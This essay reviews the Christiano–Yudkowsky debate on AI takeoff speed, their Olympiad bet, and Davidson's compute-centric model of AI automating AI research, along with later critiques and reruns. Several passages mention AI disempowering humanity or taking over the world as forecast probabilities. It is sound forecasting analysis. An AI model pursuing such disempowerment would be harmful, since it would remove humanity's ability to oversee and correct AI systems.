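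Alexander sides with Christiano here too. He sees a gradual path from Codex, which already helped programmers a little, to systems that do more and more of the research, until a breakthrough needs only 0.001 hours of human work. He disputes the idea that only a fully general AI could do two thirds of AI research, citing laboratories where interns do much of the work and the professor solves the hardest problems. This is weak evidence, because the interns have general human intelligence too. His better argument is that after a long period of gradual progress, someone who predicts a huge, imminent jump needs specific evidence for it, and Yudkowsky's examples show only that such jumps can happen.

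### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Both men could see the same language models as support for their own view. Yudkowsky found the appearance of the GPT models surprisingly sudden. A commenter, Matthew Barnett, replied with results showing that the GPT models mostly continued the existing trend on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text used to measure how well a model predicts the next word.

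The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that the trend's continuation was itself news. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, so the overall line stays straight only if somebody keeps finding new methods. Alexander thought this interesting but beside the point, since progress would still be gradual. Gwern's more serious objection was that nobody could have told from the prediction scores at what level a model would become useful. A model might improve by one point every year, be useless in year 20 and be able to take over the world in year 21. Yudkowsky called it a shell game to point to these smooth curves and then promise smooth changes in what AI can do.

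Christiano replied that this was "totally bogus" and was willing to forecast the jobs AI would do, the money people would pay for it, or any other measure Yudkowsky cared to name. Yudkowsky did not take up this fair challenge. Gwern had shown that people can't use a smooth score to predict when an important ability will arrive, but that doesn't mean the ability will arrive all at once.

Alexander's verdict on the debate was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". On the forecasting site Metaculus, users gave Christiano's criterion a 69% chance of being met, about four points lower than before the debate. Rafael Harth had surveyed readers on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), and the median moved from 5 to 7. The two results, which Alexander calls similar, agree only in direction. Both moved toward Yudkowsky, but only the survey's median ended on his side.

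Forecasters have since moved further toward his view. The figure on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) was 57% by April 2025 and the same in October. A related Metaculus question, WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), concerns the date instead of the order, and forecasters gave a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050.

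### The Olympiad bet

After much searching, the two men found one question on which they disagreed and which would be settled soon. According to Alexander, the question was whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, "before 2025". Yudkowsky thought this "a little bit more likely" than the other man did.

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. Yudkowsky gave more than a 16% chance. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

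The difference in dates decided who won. In 2024 a Google system scored 28 points out of 42, short of gold, and took longer than contestants are allowed. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) recounts that in July 2025 models from both companies solved five of the six problems and scored 35, exactly enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Under Alexander's deadline, Christiano would have won. Neither model solved problem six, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule, so his other forecast held up.

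Christiano had agreed in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability:

log₂(16% ÷ 8%) = 1

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(92% ÷ 84%), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano at first wrote that someone who trusted both men equally should give Yudkowsky double weight if an AI won. A commenter thought this was far too strong, since neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano largely agreed.

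The choice of problems also helped the models. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) cites difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems the models solved were rated 25 or below, and the sixth was rated 50. AI had already solved an Olympiad problem rated 40 the year before. An ordinary contest, with two hard problems, would have been a better test. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

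That is some evidence about the speed of progress but very little about jumps. Christiano had warned that the bet would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Yet he also wrote that a clear win might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, as a sign that engineering effort mattered more than steady scaling. It is unclear why such a narrow test should change his estimate so much.

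A bet on economic growth would have been more relevant. In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10%, driven by automation, before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

### The view from late 2026

In the 2021 chat, Christiano predicted that AI would "move slowly through the human range on many tasks", but in mathematics it has moved quickly. After the two models won gold in July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought it likely that many or all of the remaining obstacles would be overcome within his career. By late 2026, AI was proving famous open theorems. There were weaker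 forerunners, as Christiano would expect, but each stage came little more than a year after the last.

He predicted investment more accurately. He had told Yudkowsky to expect hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps trillions, to be invested in AI before any takeoff. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five big technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together made about $97 billion of capital investments in 2020. The total passed $400 billion in 2025 and is on course to pass $800 billion in 2026. Yudkowsky had not ruled out such spending, but he predicted that bureaucratic obstacles would keep it from adding much to GDP.

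So far AI has added little to the American economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. Most of the equipment is imported, and imports do not count towards GDP. Furman's figures leave out any gains from using AI, and he calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues also find small effects on productivity, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. American productivity growth has risen from 1.3% a year before the pandemic to 2.4% since 2022, but the evidence is too thin to credit AI, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

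Yudkowsky described this gap between ability and output, which counts somewhat in his favour. But the early part of a gradual takeoff would look the same, since Christiano never said that fast growth would start by 2026. GDP is also an imperfect measure, because even a thousandfold difference in what AI can do can barely affect it. If AI made half of all goods ten times cheaper and didn't change the price of the rest, the cost of buying the same goods as before would fall by 45%. If it made that half ten thousand times cheaper, the cost would fall by almost 50%.

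Short timelines are a bigger threat to Christiano's criterion, because the sooner a one-year doubling comes, the less time there is for a four-year doubling before it. A four-year doubling needs average growth of 19% a year. If growth is only 3% in the first year, it must average 25% over the other three. If it is 3% in each of the first two years, it must average 37% over the last two, and if it is 3% in each of the first three, it must reach 83% in the final year. Yudkowsky asked in the chat what would happen to the prediction if "all hell breaks loose in 2025 instead of 2055". Christiano answered that some of its important assumptions would then have failed, and that he "wouldn't put much stock in it".

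## How fast will progress go once AI does AI research?

Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at AI research to come before AI that is great at it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) tried to estimate the number of years between the two. He kept Cotra's assumption that enough effective compute will produce AGI, and added the effects of increased investment once AI's value is clear and of research done by AI itself. He measured from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned for them in 2020, to when it could do all of them.

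Alexander writes "jobs" instead of cognitive tasks, and readers objected that AI wouldn't be searching their lofts for leaks. Davidson counts only the cognitive part of a job, so he includes a plumber's diagnosis of the fault but not the physical repair. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably put the AI to work within a year if they made it a priority. The number of years therefore depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. When Alexander retracted the phrase "slow takeoff", he replaced it with this number.

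### Crossing the gap

The effective FLOP gap is the increase in effective training compute needed during takeoff, to get from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AGI. Davidson's central estimate is that AGI takes 10,000 times more, but he thinks anything from ten times to 100 million times is plausible.

He admits that his evidence is loose. GPT-3 took about 300 times more effective compute than GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, making it about 100,000-fold. Brain size suggests a much smaller gap. A brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 120. Training a model ten times larger takes about 100 times more compute, so the whole gap would be about 100-fold. The difficulty of fitting AI into part of a job also narrows the gap. If companies must reorganise their work before AI can do a fifth of it,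 AI good enough to be worth the trouble may arrive only shortly before AI that can do everything.

The gap cannot be larger than the distance from existing models to AGI. Davidson put the largest training run at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the amount needed to train AGI at 10^36, a difference of 11.5 orders of magnitude. His summary gives 7.5, which Alexander rightly suspected was an error.

A reviewer of the draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought the gap was probably wider than 10,000-fold. The reviewer argued that AI's abilities are much more uneven than people's, so comparisons of brain size, or of progress within one field, give only a minimum for the gap. Davidson had in effect averaged several minimums, when he should have given most weight to the largest. The objection is sound, and it implies a longer takeoff.

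The original interactive model started with effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap takes ten years to cross:

log(10,000) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 10

Davidson expects the pace to pick up when investors "wake up", which he assumes happens once AI can do about 6% of tasks. Spending on chips then doubles about every three years, a guess based partly on how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. Developers also use a larger share of the world's existing chips for their biggest training run, which doesn't require new factories. The full *Takeoff speeds report* describes a scenario in which one company buys most of a year's output from the chipmaker TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia and trains a model 100 times larger than any before it, which would be enough to cross the gap if it were only 100-fold.

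| Calculation by Davidson | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, rising investment only | 8 |
| Full model, no AI help with research | 12 |
| Full model, with AI help | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 |

AI's help with research therefore shortens the takeoff from twelve years to five. Two other factors reduce it to three. The simulations exclude large gaps when AGI is easy to train, which lowers the median gap to about 2,000-fold, and they account for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Alexander reports only the three-year figure, and says it would worry him less if he were sure AI could not already do 20% of jobs.

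The simulations give a median date of 2043 for full automation. Takeoff lasts less than ten months in 10% of them and more than twelve years in another 10%.

### A hundred million researchers

Alexander could not follow all the mathematics, but he liked one sample calculation of how long AGI would need to make AI software twice as efficient. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now take two years to do this, which is 40,000 researcher-years. Discoveries get harder, so suppose the job takes 100 times as much work by the time AGI arrives, which is 4 million researcher-years.

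Training AGI in this example takes 10^32 FLOP over four months, which requires hardware that does about 10^25 FLOP/s. If the developer then uses a tenth of that hardware for research, and each copy needs 10^16 FLOP/s, it can run 100 million copies:

4,000,000 researcher-years ÷ 100,000,000 researchers = 0.04 years

That is about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month. One reader objected that most AIs would work on stock trading, medicine or defence instead of research. The calculation already allows for that, because it assumes only a tenth of the hardware goes to research.

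This estimate doesn't account for researchers getting in each other's way. A hundred million AI copies are 5,000 times as many as 20,000 people, who would need 200 years for the same job. If research speed rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, the copies would be about 71 times faster than the people and would need nearly three years. Davidson's full model includes such a penalty, which is one of its most important assumptions.

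What happens next depends on the returns to research. Davidson assumes that each doubling of all the software research ever done brings 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of software. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/1.25), or about 1.74, times as much work as the last. But software that is twice as efficient also lets the same chips run twice as many researchers:

1.74 ÷ 2 = 0.87

With returns of 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first took a month, any number of doublings would take less than eight months in total, as long as progress didn't hit physical limits. If returns were below one, each doubling would take longer than the last. A return of one is the threshold in Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction. Davidson thinks runaway progress from software alone is more likely than not, and expects superintelligence within a year of AGI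 even if experiments and long training runs slow things down.

### What more AI cannot speed up

Alexander illustrates the sceptics' case with a time traveller who brings the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. The Romans would still need centuries to develop coal, steel and microchip industries. AI research has similar obstacles, since a training run can take months and a chip factory takes years to build.

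Davidson represents this with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, K is the labour of AIs on the tasks they can do, L is human labour on the rest, and a is the share of tasks that AI does. The number ρ says how well more of one kind of labour makes up for a shortage of the other. Davidson uses −0.5. Suppose the shares are equal and K, L and Y all start at 1. As K grows without limit, K^(−0.5) shrinks to nothing, which leaves:

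Y = (0.5 × 1)^(−2) = 4

If AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises output at most fourfold as long as human labour on the other half stays fixed. If the displaced workers move to the other half, labour there doubles and the limit becomes eightfold. With this reallocation, the general limit is 1/(1−a)³, where a is the share of tasks AI can do. The limit is about double at 20% of tasks, 64-fold at 75% and a thousandfold at 90%.

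One reader objected that economists agree ρ is negative, and that the whole result depends on AI replacing human researchers. Davidson already uses a negative ρ. The second point is largely right, because the explosion comes from assuming that AI's share of research tasks keeps rising to 100%.

Alexander contradicts himself about ρ. He first says that zero means no bottlenecks, and later that a value close to zero means bottlenecks completely dominate. The first statement is closer to the truth. At zero the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which has no upper limit, although with equal shares each doubling of AI labour raises output by only 41%. Bottlenecks dominate completely as ρ falls towards minus infinity. He may have been thinking of the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which approaches zero in that case. This elasticity is two thirds in Davidson's model.

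Davidson also sets aside some tasks that thinking alone can't do because they need equipment. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise GDP only about sixfold. For software research, the scarce equipment is computing power for experiments. The reviewer suggested this might not limit progress much, since researchers can often test a new design on models far smaller than the largest. But MIT FutureTech found that most efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run, so small experiments could miss them.

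### How much depends on the assumptions

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change the parameters and see the results. Alexander found it easy to change the date but much harder to remove the explosion. He could remove it by making research very hard to divide among many workers or by making bottlenecks very severe, but he thought both settings unrealistic. The "conservative" preset also removed it, even after he restored those two parameters, and he could not tell why.

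Scott Alexander concluded that the forecast of takeoff speed was more robust than the forecast date. That is true if the changes are measured in years. When Davidson reran the simulations with AGI needing about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the median date moved nine years, from 2043 to 2034, while the median takeoff shortened by only 1.2 years, from 2.9 to 1.7. But the proportional changes are similar, since both the wait from 2023 and the takeoff shrank by a little under half. The robust result is that progress accelerates, and Davidson largely builds that in by assuming that AI's abilities grow continuously with effective compute and that AI can do a growing share of the research.

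A critic who read the code of Davidson's model found that raising the compute needed for full automation to 1,000 times Davidson's estimate, while leaving the requirement for 20% automation unchanged, makes investors wake up to AI about two and a half years earlier. This odd result arises because the code places every level of automation on a single curve, so stretching the curve above 20% also stretches it below. The compute needed for 5% automation falls from about 4 × 10^30 FLOP to 3 × 10^29. When the critic rewrote the code to separate the two ends of the curve, the change no longer affected the early dates.

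The same critic disputed Davidson's conclusion that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. Davidson had found that shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three, because weaker AI gave less help beforehand. The critic objected that this changes one parameter and holds the rest fixed, whereas whatever slows takeoff, such as difficulty fitting AI into companies, might also reduce the help that early AI gives.

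Other reviewers disagreed about whether Davidson's dates were too early or too late. Kannegieter gave him five arguments for later dates. The reviewer who wanted a wider gap still thought AGI might come this decade through some trick that Davidson's model could not represent, such as chain of thought, in which an AI reasons in steps before it answers. That was a good guess about where progress would come from. Davidson had estimated that letting AI think for longer, in place of some training, would make his best-guess date about five years earlier, but he left this out of his main results, and the reviewer urged him to include it.

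Readers of Alexander's post raised the possibility of a plateau. One said his Tesla's self-driving software had improved very quickly and then become no more useful for three years. Another, who had seen models being built, said the real constraint was the new data and engineering problems that come with each increase in scale, rather than money for computing. Davidson listed the omission of data as a limitation of his takeoff model, and expected that gathering data, along with other practical work, would make takeoff somewhat longer.

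Davidson answers the MIRI school briefly, giving about a 6% chance that AI will jump ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress around the human level. To strengthen the other side's chimpanzee analogy, he imagines that evolution had been selecting animals for speed, produced cheetahs and falcons, and then happened on humans, who built cars and rockets. He accepts this as modest evidence for sudden jumps, but notes that it is a single imagined case. Alexander adds that a new paradigm could arrive at any level of compute, since a clever enough person might think of it today. He concludes that Davidson has modelled only the current approach to AI, and that people who expect a different one will not like the model.

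A reader who later reviewed Davidson's post on his conclusions, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, still called it "(unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

### From ability to power

Davidson expects the world to change more slowly than AI's abilities do. If people can control AGI, he thinks AI will take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing 95%, because of regulation, resistance from workers and caution. He also gives a 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy. Yudkowsky had made a more extreme version of that prediction.

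Delays matter inside the laboratory too. The reviewer pointed out that research can accelerate without limit only if the time between finding an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. Davidson's model includes no such delay for AI software.

Alexander's follow-up, *Tales Of Takeover In CCF-World*, considers what could go wrong in a world like Davidson's, where people have handed large parts of the economy to millions of roughly human-level AIs.

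### Do forecasters follow the mood?

The debate over Cotra's report had made Alexander suspect that forecasters fit their models to "vibes", his word for prevailing opinion. They can do this without cheating. Davidson's model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, and if such a model gives an absurd date, its maker keeps revisiting the parameters until the date seems sane. In 2023 the prevailing view put human-level AI in the 2030s or early 2040s, and Davidson's model gave 2043.

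Cotra's model left out AI help with research, but she had by then moved her own median to 2040, earlier than the date from the model that included it. Alexander joked that somebody should discover a new consideration pointing to the mid-2030s, which would also match prevailing opinion. A commenter replied that there was no contradiction, because Cotra's revision already accounted for AI speeding up research. Alexander was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, since there was no prevailing opinion for it to match and it sounded "kind of crazy".

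Platt's Law, which says that forecasts always put strong AI about thirty years away, is an older form of the suspicion that forecasters follow the mood of their time. Cotra's report fits the law, with a median 32 years away, but Davidson's median was only 20 years away. This counts against the number thirty, but forecasters could still be following the mood, because the mood changed too. A better test is to keep the same model and put in new measurements.

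### Running the model again

In 2025, John Crox did roughly that and moved the forecast date for full automation to around 2030. He gives the original date as 2040, the interactive model's result, while the median of Davidson's simulations is 2043.

Crox made two changes. The first was to use Epoch AI's measurements of effective compute, which was growing about twelvefold a year. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The second was to use his own estimate that the best AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then applied Davidson's gap to work out how much more compute full automation would need, and got 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. He averaged three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and about 2035, to get 2030.

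The first change is a fair test of the model and accounts for about half of the shift. The second depends on a number that Crox could only estimate as between 1% and 10%, but it removes the forecast's reliance on most of Cotra's biological assumptions, because the forecast now starts from what existing AI can do.

Faster growth also makes a short takeoff possible without help from AI. At twelvefold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes 3.7 years, close to the three years that Davidson got by counting on AI to speed up AI research. Crox doubts that such growth can continue much beyond 2030, when training runs would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

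His fastest scenario, in which AI could do every task by the end of 2026, was too fast. In his central scenario, AI can do at least 20% of AI research by then and investment surges. Investment has in fact surged.

The *AI 2027* scenario is about a year ahead of Crox's central one. In *AI 2027*, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.
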